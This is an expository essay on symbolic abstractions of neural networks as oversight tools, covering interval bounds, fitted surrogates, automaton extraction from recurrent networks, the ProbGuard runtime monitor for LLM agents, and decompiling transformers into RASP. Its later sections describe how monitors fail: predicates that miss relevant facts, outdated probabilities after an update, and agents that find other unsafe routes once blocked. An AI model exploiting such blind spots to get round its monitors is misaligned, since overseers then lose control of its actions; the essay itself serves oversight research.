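# Symbolic abstractions of neural networks as tools for AI oversight

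## What a symbolic abstraction of a neural network is

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers chosen by a training procedure rather than a programmer. The biggest networks contain billions or even trillions of these numbers, and nobody can tell what such a network will do by reading them. A symbolic abstraction describes the network in discrete, readable parts (states, rules, program lines, equations, bounds) and omits some of the detail. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026), a review of 273 studies, includes some toy examples. One is a rule that rates a patient as high risk if he is over 60 and smokes. Another is a program of a few lines that adds two points for a fever and one for a cough, then checks whether the total is at least two.

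People want symbolic abstractions mainly because human memory and attention are limited. Sun (2026), in *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, compares these abstractions to traffic lights. Self-driving cars might manage a crossing without lights because each car could model the whole scene, but a pedestrian or a city regulator cannot inspect those models and still needs red and green. But once two different situations have the same symbol, nobody can tell them apart by reasoning about the symbol. Sun's essay contains no experiments, though this point hardly depends on them.

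### Weights, activations and layers

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) treats a network as a graph in which every node takes in numbers, performs an operation and passes a number on. Most nodes do one of two things. Some multiply each incoming number by a constant, called a weight, and add up the results, often with another constant. Others apply a fixed nonlinear function, most often the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Without nonlinear functions, stacking nodes would gain nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. The nodes are usually arranged in an input layer, any number of hidden layers and an output layer.

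An activation is the number a node produces when the network processes a particular input. Activations depend on the input, while weights stay fixed after training.

A very small network makes this concrete:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

The network has two inputs, two hidden nodes and one output. The weights into the first hidden node are +1 and −1, those into the second are −1 and +1, and both weights into the output are +1. On the input (0.7, 0.2), the hidden activations are 0.5 and 0, and the output is 0.5. Swapping the inputs swaps the hidden activations but doesn't change the output.

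Language models use a more specific design called the transformer. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. At each token's position, every layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a running sum and calls the running total the residual stream. It has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

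Some layers of a transformer apply ordinary weights and activation functions to each position separately. The others consist of attention heads, which carry information between positions. For each token, a head computes how much to take from that token and from each earlier one, mixes their vectors in those proportions, and adds a transformed version of the mixture to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues show that the heads in a layer operate independently and that their outputs add up. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to describe a transformer piece by piece, because one can examine each term of a sum separately. But their reverse engineering in 2021 covered only toy models with at most two layers, all of them attention layers, while GPT-3 already had 96 layers.

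### Three descriptions of one small network

Suppose that both inputs of f lie between 0 and 1, so that the possible inputs fill a square.

The network's output is exactly |x1 − x2|, the gap between the inputs. If x1 is larger, the first ReLU outputs x1 − x2 and the second outputs 0. If x2 is larger, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs x2 − x1. This holds for every pair of numbers, inside the square or outside it. The equation doesn't show how the network computes the output, or even that it has two hidden nodes. The derivation was short because it only had to check two patterns of active and inactive ReLUs. With n ReLUs there can be up to 2^n patterns, and as Albarghouthi explains, exact methods may have to consider them all in the worst case.

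Interval bounds avoid the case analysis by running the network on ranges instead of single numbers. With both inputs between 0 and 1, x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, and ReLU turns that range into 0 to 1. The other hidden node gets the same range, and adding the two puts the output between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but loose, since the real maximum is 1. An output of 2 would need both hidden activations to equal 1 at once, but whenever one is positive the other is 0. The interval method can't rule this case out because it keeps a range for each node but no record of how the nodes depend on one another.

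Albarghouthi's remedy is a richer shape called a zonotope, which writes each quantity as a centre plus multiples of unknowns that range from −1 to 1. Two quantities that share an unknown stay linked. If d stands for x1 − x2, his rule for a ReLU whose input runs from −1 to 1 replaces ReLU(d) with 0.25 + 0.5d + 0.25e and ReLU(−d) with 0.25 − 0.5d + 0.25e′, where e and e′ are fresh unknowns. The d terms cancel in the sum, leaving 0.5 + 0.25e + 0.25e′, which runs from 0 to 1, the network's exact range. But the result no longer contains d, so it doesn't relate the output to the inputs, and nobody could use it to predict what the network returns at a given point.

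A surrogate is a smaller model fitted to data to reproduce a network's outputs. If someone runs f on a thousand inputs where x1 happens to be at least as large as x2, the simplest formula that matches every output is x1 − x2. But at (0, 1) this formula gives −1, while the network gives 1.

The formula x1 − x2 is provably exact wherever x1 is at least x2, because there the first ReLU never cuts anything off and the second always gives 0. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) covers work by Serra and colleagues, who search larger networks for ReLUs that never switch in this way and simplify the network without changing its predictions. The formula can therefore describe half the square exactly, but it is a bad guess about the whole square. It counts as an exact description only when somebody has named the region and proved the formula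 for every point in it.

### Size, fidelity and soundness

Size is the least settled of the three measures. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish the number of entities in a description, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. They note that different measures of simplicity may rank the same explanations differently, and they expect accuracy and simplicity to conflict in some cases. For f the saving is trivial, because one short equation replaces only six weights. For a large network, reducing size is the main purpose of the abstraction, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines an interpretation as a causal graph much smaller than the model's own. Intelligibility is harder to formalise than size. The same paper's glossary describes a mechanistic explanation as a symbolic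 algorithm that people can understand, but does not formally define this. Stan and colleagues warn that symbolic form alone does not guarantee understanding, which also depends on notation, the number of conditions and whether the names mean something to the reader. *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (2026) describes projecting away non-essential details, but someone still has to decide which details are essential.

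Fidelity is the share of tested inputs on which the description and the network give the same answer. *NN2Rules* (2022), a method that extracts lists of rules from networks, uses this definition. For numerical outputs, where exact agreement is rare, *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) divides each error by the larger of the two answers, ignoring signs, and subtracts the average from 1. Both scores depend heavily on how the test inputs are chosen, so a fidelity figure means little without a description of those inputs. On inputs with x1 above x2, the surrogate x1 − x2 scores 100 per cent by the first definition and 1 by the second. On inputs spread evenly over the whole square, the first score falls to 50 per cent. The second falls to 0, because every error where x1 is below x2 is twice the size of the network's output.

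Even an accurate measure of how closely a surrogate matches its network can mislead readers about what the surrogate has captured. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted surrogates to networks that predict numerical quantities, using synthetic and real data. Some surrogates matched the network closely but missed what made it predict better than simpler models. In several cases, the surrogate predicted less accurately than a linear model trained directly on the data.

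Soundness concerns all inputs, tested or not. An abstraction is sound if whatever one proves of it is true of the network on every input covered. For bounds this means that for every x in the region, f(x) lies inside the range that the abstraction gives for the region. Such an abstraction is an over-approximation: it allows everything the network can do and possibly more. The range from 0 to 2 proves that f never returns a negative number. It cannot prove that f stays below 1.5, although f does. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved that the gap is no accident of badly chosen examples. For any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid specification over those points that interval analysis cannot prove. (Writers on rule extraction sometimes use "sound" more loosely, for a rule that reflects something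 the network really does.)

| Description of f | Answer at (0, 1) | Fidelity where x1 is at least x2 | Fidelity over the whole square | Sound over the whole square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference of x1 and x2 | 1 | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| Interval bounds | Between 0 and 2 | Does not apply | Does not apply | Yes, but loose |
| Fitted surrogate, x1 − x2 | −1 | 100% | 50% | No |

Fidelity does not apply to the bounds because they give a range, and there is no single answer to compare with the network's.

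More testing would probably have exposed the surrogate's errors, but passing more tests would not have guaranteed that it was sound. A systematic search for disagreements can provide that guarantee. The *Trustworthy Machine Learning* survey describes how Emine and colleagues shrink an ensemble of decision trees (a different kind of model from a neural network) without changing any of its predictions. Their algorithm proposes a smaller ensemble, looks for an input on which it disagrees with the original, adds that input as a constraint, and repeats until no such input exists. Later researchers shrank the ensembles further by guaranteeing identical predictions only within a region of plausible inputs.

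### What an overseer might want a description for

An overseer is a person, institution or automated checker responsible for judging whether an AI system behaves acceptably. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists monitoring, auditing, prediction and control among the practical goals of research into networks' inner workings. Control means changing the system rather than judging it. Most of an overseer's work consists of four tasks, which have different requirements.

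To predict behaviour, the overseer needs an abstraction with high fidelity on the inputs the system will receive. The abstraction should also be small if a person will make the predictions. Soundness helps but is not enough. For example, the range from 0 to 2 is sound but almost useless for predicting f(0.7, 0.2).

Ruling out a failure instead requires a sound abstraction with bounds tight enough to exclude the failure. If an output above 3 would be dangerous, the interval bounds are enough to rule it out for f. A fidelity score could not rule it out, because the sample may have missed the one bad input. The proof can also be long if only a computer will check it.

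A monitor is a program that watches the system while it runs and can raise an alarm. The description it uses has to be small enough to evaluate quickly. It also has to have high fidelity on the rare dangerous inputs in particular, because a good average can hide failures on them. Suppose a monitor sees only the inputs of f and should warn whenever the output will exceed 0.9. If it is built on the surrogate, it gives no warning at (0, 1), where the output is 1. If it is built on the 0-to-2 range, it warns either every time or never, because the range is the same for every input in the square.

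Explaining an incident starts from one input that the network got wrong, so fidelity at that input and similar ones matters more than average fidelity. *NN2Rules* reports fidelity separately for the test cases that the network got wrong, because people often consult explanations to debug errors. Even an abstraction that is faithful at those inputs may not fully explain the incident. An investigator with the equation can say that f returned 1 at (0, 1) because the inputs were 1 apart. But comparing outputs can't show that the second hidden node produced the output and the first contributed nothing, because that is a fact about the inside of the network.

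Researchers disagree about which descriptions of a network are worth having. Some think a small copy of its behaviour is enough, such as an automaton, which has a list of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Others believe that trained networks contain programs that people can read out. Verification researchers want an abstraction to come with a proof, whether it is a set of bounds or a smaller network with merged neurons, and some researchers in a related area build the proof from an interpretation of how the network operates. Those who study sparse features (nameable patterns in the activations, only a few of which are present at a time) consider a partial description useful. Another group would write rules over named internal states and leave the rest of the network undescribed. Sceptics doubt that any compact description of a capable network will hold on every input.

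## The view that a small copy of the behaviour is enough

Overseers mostly want to know what a system does, such as which requests it refuses, whether it ever deletes a file without asking, and how it responds to a red light. On this view, they can study a surrogate instead of the network's weights, provided that the surrogate is small and behaves the same way as the network. The classic choice is a finite automaton, whose rules give the next state for each combination of current state and input symbol. It begins in a start state and accepts a string if it ends in a state marked as accepting.

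Automata are attractive because a computer can answer many questions about them completely. Suppose c stands for an AI system asking the user to confirm, d stands for it deleting a file, and a 20-state automaton accepts exactly the sequences of actions the system can produce. To check the rule "no d before the first c", a program pairs each state with whether c has occurred yet and searches the resulting 40 combinations. This method, called model checking, settles the question for sequences of any length.

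An algorithm can also decide in polynomial time whether two deterministic automata are equivalent, as Marzouk (2020) notes in a master's thesis, *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*. An overseer with an automaton for each version of a system could therefore check whether an update had changed its behaviour. Marzouk's long-term aim is a compiler that turns a network's weights into a symbolic program that engineers can debug with ordinary software tools.

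But any such proof about the automaton holds for the network only if the two behave alike, so it matters a lot where the automaton comes from and how anyone checks it against the network.

### Learning an automaton by asking questions

Most of this research concerns recurrent neural networks, the usual design for text before transformers. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and computes each new state vector from the previous one and the current symbol, as h(t+1) = g(h(t), x(t+1)). A classifier turns the last state vector into "accept" or "reject". The network is therefore a kind of state machine, but its states are vectors of real numbers and there may be infinitely many.

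In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) obtained small automata from trained recurrent neural networks with Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm, L\*. L\* learns an unknown automaton from a teacher that answers two types of query. For a membership query, the teacher says whether a particular string belongs to the language. For an equivalence query, it either confirms that a proposed automaton is correct or returns a counterexample, a string that the automaton classifies wrongly. Weiss and colleagues used the trained network as the teacher.

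Suppose a network has learned to accept strings of *a*'s and *b*'s with an even number of *a*'s. L\* builds an observation table in which each row is the beginning of a string, each column is an ending, and each cell records whether the network accepts the two joined together. At first the only ending is the empty one. The network accepts the empty string, which has zero *a*'s, and accepts *b* but rejects *a*. Because the results for *a* and the empty string differ, L\* gives *a* its own state and tests its extensions. The network accepts *aa* and rejects *ab*. Every extension now matches one of the two existing states, so L\* can propose the correct automaton after five membership queries. It has an accepting state for "even" and a rejecting state for "odd", the letter *a* switches between them, and *b* changes nothing.

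Other endings matter when the first proposal is wrong. If none of the training strings had more than two a's, a network that accepts everything except strings with exactly one a would have classified them all correctly. L\* gets the same five answers from this network and proposes the same automaton. But an equivalence query can return aaa, which the network accepts and the automaton rejects. The automaton treats aa like the empty string, but when one more a is added to each, the network accepts aaa and rejects a. L\* therefore adds the string a as a new ending.

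| Beginning | With nothing added | With a added |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accept | reject |
| a | reject | accept |
| b | accept | reject |
| aa | accept | accept |
| ab | reject | accept |
| aaa | accept | accept |
| aab | accept | accept |

The row for aa now differs from the rows for the empty string and a, so aa becomes a third state. The next automaton has one state for no a's, one for a single a and one for two or more. It matches the faulty network on every string, and a reader can see from it what the network got wrong.

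The equivalence query is difficult because nobody can try every string. Weiss and colleagues approximate it by building a second automaton, dividing the network's state vectors into regions and treating each region as a state. A program then explores both automata side by side, starting with a single region that contains every state vector. For the even-number network, the empty string and the string "a" fall into the same region but lead to different states in the L\* automaton. One of the two automata must be wrong, so the program runs both strings through the network. The network accepts one and rejects the other, as the L\* automaton predicts, so the program splits the region. If the L\* automaton had been wrong, the program would have returned the string it misclassified as a counterexample.

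Every counterexample found this way is a real disagreement with the network. Finding none is weaker evidence because, as Weiss and colleagues point out, the two automata can agree with each other without matching the network.

### Errors in networks that had passed their tests

The method worked well on small languages. The Tomita languages are a standard benchmark of seven simple languages over two letters (the fifth requires an even number of each letter). Weiss and colleagues trained a network on each and recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds every time. They also trained networks on random ten-state automata over three letters. The extracted automata agreed with these networks on at least 99.9 per cent of random strings of 1,000 letters. An older method, which divides every dimension of the state vector into equal intervals, often produced more than 60,000 states for the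 same networks and did not finish in 1,000 seconds.

The results for networks that only seemed to have learned their task are more interesting for oversight. One network was trained to recognise simple email addresses and scored 100 per cent on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, extraction showed that it also accepted 25.net, 2hs.net and 5x.nem, none of which contains an @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexamples in 400 seconds. Another network, trained to recognise balanced parentheses, made no errors on about 44,000 training strings but accepted an unbalanced string. Weiss and colleagues call such cases "annoyingly frequent".

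For the email network, though, extraction never produced a usable copy. After about three minutes, L\* proposed an automaton with 134 states that did hardly better than chance at predicting the network's outputs on the training set, and the next refinement ran out of time. The three bad addresses would still have helped an overseer looking for bugs, but not one who wanted something to model-check.

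Extraction from the parentheses network had a different limit. Each automaton L\* proposed handled nesting up to some depth, and each counterexample raised that depth by one, until the extraction stopped at eight. No finite automaton can track unlimited nesting, so none could exactly copy a network that had learned the rule perfectly.

### Extraction from recorded runs

Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, don't use equivalence queries. They run the network on a sample of strings and build a tree in which each prefix has its own state, labelled with the network's answer. With the even-number network and the sample aa and ab, the tree has four states, one each for the empty string, a, aa and ab. The tree reproduces the network's answers on the sample but rejects any string that is not in the tree.

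Next, a program merges two states if the network gives the same answer for both and their state vectors point in almost the same direction (a cosine similarity above 0.99 in most of the experiments). Here it should merge aa with the empty string and ab with a. That creates loops, so the automaton can now process long strings. But none of the sample strings began with b, so the start state has no move for b, and the automaton rejects b although the network accepts it. A larger sample would fix this.

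With 300 sample strings, the method always found the correct automaton for six of the seven Tomita languages, and in three of five runs for the remaining one. Merrill and Tsilivis also found that extraction became easier if they kept training a network after it had reached perfect accuracy. For the sixth language, the method needed far fewer samples to find the correct automaton after 20 passes through the training data than after two, though the network scored 100 per cent at both points. They suspect that longer training pushes the activations towards their extreme values, leaving fewer distinct states. If longer training has the same effect on larger networks, developers could make a system easier to copy without changing its test scores. Both this method and the equivalence check of Weiss and colleagues need access to the network's state vectors, which an outside overseer may not have.

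Both methods assume a short alphabet, but sensor readings and other numerical inputs can take any value. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) extends state merging to automata whose moves carry ranges of numbers instead of letters. Someone first has to divide the possible inputs into classes, such as positive and negative numbers. Within a class, each move carries the smallest range that covers the inputs seen so far. If the recorded runs begin with 1.4, 1.9, 2.3 and 3.39, the first move covers everything from 1.4 to 3.39.

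The result is an over-approximation of the recorded runs, because it accepts every run in the sample that the network accepted, and usually many more. It isn't an over-approximation of the network, because the network may accept unsampled strings that the automaton rejects. Slimi and colleagues acknowledge this and measure fidelity instead. They report 100 per cent fidelity on all seven Tomita languages and on numerical versions of them, but they haven't yet tried the method on a real task. If the classes they choose are too coarse, the automaton can treat two runs as identical when the network classifies them differently, and a person has to try finer classes.

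### Whether anyone can check the copy

Marzouk proved that no algorithm can check in general whether an automaton is an exact copy of a network, meaning that it gives each string the same weight (roughly, a probability) as the network does. His results concern recurrent ReLU networks that act as language models and automata that attach probabilities to their moves.

The proof starts with a single-state automaton. At each step it either writes the letter a or stops, with probability 1/2 each, so a string of n a's has probability 1/2^(n+1). Marzouk then builds a network whose state vector simulates a computer program one step at a time. While the program is running, the network gives the same probabilities as the automaton. If the program halts, the network's probabilities change. The network and the automaton are therefore equivalent if and only if the program runs forever, and no algorithm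 can decide for every program whether it does.

So no algorithm can compute a distance between a network and an automaton, since a distance of zero would mean that they were equivalent. Another of his results is closer to an overseer's concerns. Given an automaton that describes a set of forbidden strings, no algorithm can always decide whether the network gives any of them a weight above some threshold.

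Supporters of automata have two good replies. The first is that the networks in the proof are unrealistic, because the construction packs the program's entire memory into the digits of a few activations, which takes unlimited precision. Merrill and Tsilivis cite research suggesting that the simpler types of recurrent network people actually train behave much more like finite-state machines. The second is that a computer with fixed precision can represent only finitely many state vectors, so in principle one could check them all, although there would be far too many to check in practice. Marzouk partly answers this by showing that deciding equivalence is EXP-hard even if the strings have a maximum length, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time in every case.

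The other reply is to give up on exact equivalence. If an overseer draws 3,000 strings at random and the automaton agrees with the network on all of them, the overseer can be 95 per cent confident that the two disagree on fewer than one string in a thousand from the same source. (If the true rate were one in a thousand, the chance of seeing no disagreement would be 0.999^3000, just under 5 per cent.) This test works for any network, however complicated, and for many purposes it's probably all an overseer needs.

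But "from the same source" is a serious restriction. The email network made no mistakes on 2,000 test strings, which by the same reasoning puts its error rate below about 0.15 per cent, yet it still accepted 25.net. An error that is very rare in random strings may be common in the strings that users or attackers send, and a surrogate can diverge from its network when the inputs change.

### A Markov chain copied from an agent's actions

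An agent built on a language model chooses actions such as moving a robot or calling a software tool. It may act differently on two occasions that look the same, so nobody expects an exact automaton for it. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) therefore models only how often the agent moves between a few situations that matter for safety. ASE, a software engineering conference, has accepted the paper for October 2026.

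The running example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. An expert writes three predicates: the stove is on, the agent is in the kitchen, and the agent has been away for at least the time limit. Each is either true or false, so there are at most eight states. The abstraction leaves out everything else, including what is in the pot and what the user just asked for. The expert also specifies which combination is unsafe and which transitions between states are impossible (in the driving version, a car that has crashed can't go on to reach its destination).

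ProbGuard then runs the agent repeatedly, translates each run into a sequence of states and counts the transitions between them. In the stove example, 31 of 184 transitions from "stove off, agent in the kitchen" lead to "stove on", a probability of 16.85 per cent. The result is a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each transition, in which the next state depends only on the current one.

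Rare moves need special treatment. If the agent never left a burning stove in the recorded runs, plain counting would make that impossible. Wang and colleagues therefore use Laplace smoothing, which adds a small constant α to the count of every permitted move:

P(i → j) = (n_ij + α) / (n_i + k_i·α)

Here n_ij is the number of recorded moves from state i to state j, n_i is the number of moves out of i, k_i is the number of permitted moves from i, and α is 1. Suppose 31 and 184 are raw counts and the state has three permitted moves. Smoothing changes 31/184 to 32/187, or 17.1 per cent. A permitted move that never occurred gets 1/187, about half a per cent, and impossible moves stay at zero.

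While the agent is working, the monitor looks up its current state and calculates the probability that it will never reach an unsafe one. Some invented numbers show how. Say that an agent in the kitchen with the stove on finishes safely with probability 0.5 at each step, stays where it is with probability 0.4 and leaves with probability 0.1. Once it has left, it comes back in time with probability 0.8 and otherwise breaks the rule. If u is the risk of an eventual violation from inside the kitchen and v is the risk from outside, then

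u = 0.4u + 0.1v and v = 0.8u + 0.2

The solution is u = 1/26 and v = 3/13, so the agent's chance of staying safe is about 96 per cent in the kitchen and 77 per cent after it leaves. With a threshold of 0.9, the monitor would intervene as soon as the agent walked out, before it had broken any rule, but with a threshold of 0.7 it would do nothing. The monitor can intervene by halting the agent or by adding to its prompt a warning that names the rule, the current state and the risky move.

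Wang and colleagues also give a condition for having enough data. They want the chain to be "probably approximately correct": with probability at least 1 − δ, its estimate of the chance of staying safe should lie within ε of the true value. Their algorithm keeps collecting runs until every state i satisfies

n_i ≥ (1.1·B)² · (2/ε²) · ln(2/δ′) · [1/4 − (max_j |1/2 − n_ij/n_i| − 2ε/3)²]

where δ′ is δ divided by the number of states. B measures how much a small error in one transition can grow when the monitor looks far ahead. With eight states, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and B = 1, about 350 recorded moves out of each state are always enough. But B enters as a square, so B = 10 would require a hundred times as many.

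For the household tasks, Wang and colleagues calculate that the guarantee requires between 530 and about 100,000 runs. In driving, a car stays in the same abstract state more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and the required number rises to between 10 million and 100 million. For driving, they therefore drop smoothing and accept a weaker guarantee, which requires between 185 and 1,016 runs. The experiments used 30 runs per scenario in both settings, so none of the results below comes from a chain with either guarantee. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and present the experiments as a test of whether the monitor is useful with little data.

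### How well the monitor worked

The household experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, in a simulated home.

| Monitor | Unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warns the agent below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Halts the agent below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Halts the agent below 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halts the agent below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
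| Halts the agent below 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |

Warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37 per cent and kept 80.4 per cent of the baseline's task completion. Halting at the same threshold reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60 per cent, but the agent completed about one task in ten. Warning at a threshold of 0.9 also beat halting at 0.5 on both measures, so how the monitor intervenes matters as well as how accurately it predicts.

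It is harder to say how much of this comes from the Markov chain. Wang and colleagues report that ProbGuard used about 12 per cent fewer tokens than AgentSpec, a system of hand-written rules, but they don't give AgentSpec's rate of unsafe behaviour on these tasks. A simple rule such as "warn the agent whenever it leaves while the stove is on", which uses the same predicates but no probabilities, might have done nearly as well.

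They also tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written control logic and contains no language model. In seven simulated scenarios that ended in a collision or a broken traffic law, the monitor always raised an alarm beforehand. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives, and its longest average warning time was 15.84 seconds. The shortest was 0.01 seconds, which is too short to be useful. At 0.7, the longest average warning time rose to 38.66 seconds, but the monitor also raised a false alarm on every safe drive. A monitor that raises an alarm on every drive will also raise one before every crash, so the longer warning time is little evidence of its ability to predict.

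In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in LLM agents. ProbGuard was the only one built on a probabilistic model. They rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of the field's nine main claims, mostly because each rests on one or two studies in narrow settings. ProbGuard's household results make the approach look promising, but they come from one small model in one simulator, so the percentages will probably differ elsewhere.

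### Missing predicates and updated agents

ProbGuard learns only the probabilities. People supply the predicates, the definition of "unsafe", the list of permitted moves and the threshold. Specifying these took about 200 lines of code for the household agent and 250 for the car. This division of labour has three advantages: the monitor works without the network's weights, the same procedure worked for both a language model and Apollo, and an overseer can read the whole list of assumptions in an afternoon.

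The drawback is that the monitor can't distinguish situations that differ only in a fact that no predicate represents. Suppose the robot forgets the stove on 40 per cent of the trips it makes out of the kitchen to carry in groceries, and never on other trips. If a quarter of all trips are for groceries, the chain assigns a 10 per cent risk to every trip. With a threshold of 0.8, the monitor raises no alarm on grocery trips, although the true chance of staying safe on them is only 60 per cent. Collecting more runs would make the 10 per cent estimate more precise but would not separate the two kinds of trip. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover an inadequate set of predicates.

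Adding predicates helps, but each one can double the number of states, and every state needs its own data. Predicates also cover only facts that somebody thought of, so the monitor will miss an accident that nobody imagined unless it passes through a state that the chain already treats as risky.

Updating the agent causes a different problem, because ProbGuard builds its chain from runs collected before deployment and doesn't change it afterwards. If the developer installs a new model or rewrites the prompt, the predicates still apply but the probabilities describe the old agent. Until somebody collects new runs, the monitor may be too lenient or too strict.

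The monitor's own interventions can have a similar effect. The chain describes an agent that nobody interrupts, and an agent that has just been warned or had its planned action blocked may do something that never appeared in the recorded runs. Dantas and colleagues describe an experiment in which a monitor blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions by agents that carry out transactions through software tools. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. That finding also comes from a single study. Wang and colleagues leave updating the chain during use to future work.

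## The view that trained networks contain programs that can be read out

Some researchers think that trained networks learn algorithms that people can recover from the weights. An automaton or a Markov chain fitted to a system's behaviour describes only what the system does. A recovered program would also describe how the system does it, so people might be able to use it to predict what happens on inputs that nobody has tried. Suppose two networks both sort every list of up to 50 numbers correctly, so testing them on such lists can't distinguish them. If the first repeatedly picks the smallest number above the last one it wrote, it will probably sort longer lists too. If the second relies on tricks that happen to work on short lists, it may fail on a list of 60 numbers.

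The main argument for this view is that networks often can't have memorised their answers. There are about a quadrillion strings of 50 bits. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer, with vectors of only 16 numbers, to pick the more common bit in such strings. It made no mistakes in their tests, even on strings up to three times as long as any it had been trained on. A network that small must be following some general procedure. But it doesn't follow that the procedure is short or that anyone could read it.

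### A programming language that fits transformers

Ordinary programming languages are a poor match for transformers. A Python program can loop any number of times, while a transformer has a fixed number of layers and works on all positions of the text in parallel. In 2021 Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, who had earlier extracted automata from recurrent networks, introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. The "select" and "aggregate" operations together correspond to an attention head. "Select" determines which positions each position takes information from, and "aggregate" combines that information. Other operations change the value at each position separately.

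Researchers first used RASP in the easier direction, from programs to networks. Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, compiles a RASP program into a transformer's weights, so the network's algorithm is known in advance. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, published the same year, Friedman, Wettig and Chen trained a modified transformer whose attention and internal values are discrete, which makes it much easier to turn into a program afterwards. Neither method can recover a program from an ordinary trained transformer.

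Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a transformer to recover RASP programs from the weights Tracr compiles them into. For training data, they generated about 533,000 random programs and compiled each one. On 1,000 new programs, the transformer wrote the exact original 26 per cent of the time and a program with the same behaviour 73 per cent of the time. The two figures differ because different programs can behave identically. In one case, one program took the absolute value of a number and the other replaced negative numbers with 0, but the number was never negative.

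Thurnherr and Riesen point out that this is still far from reading programs out of trained networks. Tracr produces weights that are mostly zeros in an orderly arrangement, while training produces dense, unstructured weights. Their decompiler also had about a thousand times as many weights as the networks it decompiled. Even a correct program may be hard to follow. They found that a person could need several minutes to work out what 5 to 12 lines of RASP do.

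### An exact translation with far too many lines

Huang and colleagues translate an entire ordinary trained transformer into a program in a dialect called D-RASP (Decompiled RASP), and then remove as much of the program as they can.

A D-RASP program begins with two variables. At each position, "token" records which token is there and "pos" records where in the text it is. Both are lists of zeros with a single 1. The transformer's first vector at position i is a sum of two parts:

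y(i) = E·token(i) + P·pos(i)

E and P are tables of learned vectors, one for each token and one for each position. An attention head scores how much position i should take from position j by multiplying y(i) and y(j) together, with a matrix A in between:

score(i, j) = y(i)ᵀ · A · y(j)

Since each y is a sum of two parts, multiplying out gives four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. The first is token(i)ᵀ(EᵀAE)token(j). The matrix EᵀAE has one row and one column for each token, so a reader can look up how strongly the head makes a "b" attend to an earlier "a". The matrix A contains the same information, but its rows and columns stand for unnamed dimensions.

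This works because everything in the residual stream is a sum, and the translation follows each part of the sum through the layers. Layer normalisation gets in the way. Before each step, a transformer subtracts the average of a vector's numbers and divides by their spread, so the effect of each part depends on all the others. Huang and colleagues replace the division with multiplication by a constant:

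(x − mean) / √(variance + ε) · γ + β  becomes  (x − mean) · γ′ + β

They prove that if the two sides are exactly equal, some D-RASP program gives the same output as the transformer on every input. For real networks, they train the constants γ′ and measure how much the behaviour changes.

The program is exact but very long, because each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten. For a transformer with four layers and four attention heads per layer, the program has 16,201,616 lines, compared with 56 for a one-layer version. Each head makes a new version of every existing variable, so the heads in the first layer turn 2 variables into 10. The layer then applies a small network, called a multilayer perceptron or MLP, to each position. Huang and colleagues split the MLP into a separate function for each variable, which turns the 10 variables into 20. The next three layers raise the number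 to 200, then 2,000, then 20,000. Each head in the fourth layer compares every pair of the 2,000 variables that exist by then, which takes 4 million lines per head.

### Pruning

To shorten the program, Huang and colleagues put an adjustable gate on each connection. Closing a gate replaces the value that passes through it with a constant, which is the same for every input and so carries no information. They then train all the gates at once to make the following total as small as possible:

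difference between the outputs of the original and the pruned network + λ · (expected number of open gates)

The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. A larger λ gives a shorter program that matches the network less well, and trying many values gives a range of programs to choose from. The method never writes out all 16 million lines, because it prunes in stages. It starts with connections between whole components, then breaks the surviving ones into individual paths, and finally prunes the separate comparisons inside each attention head.

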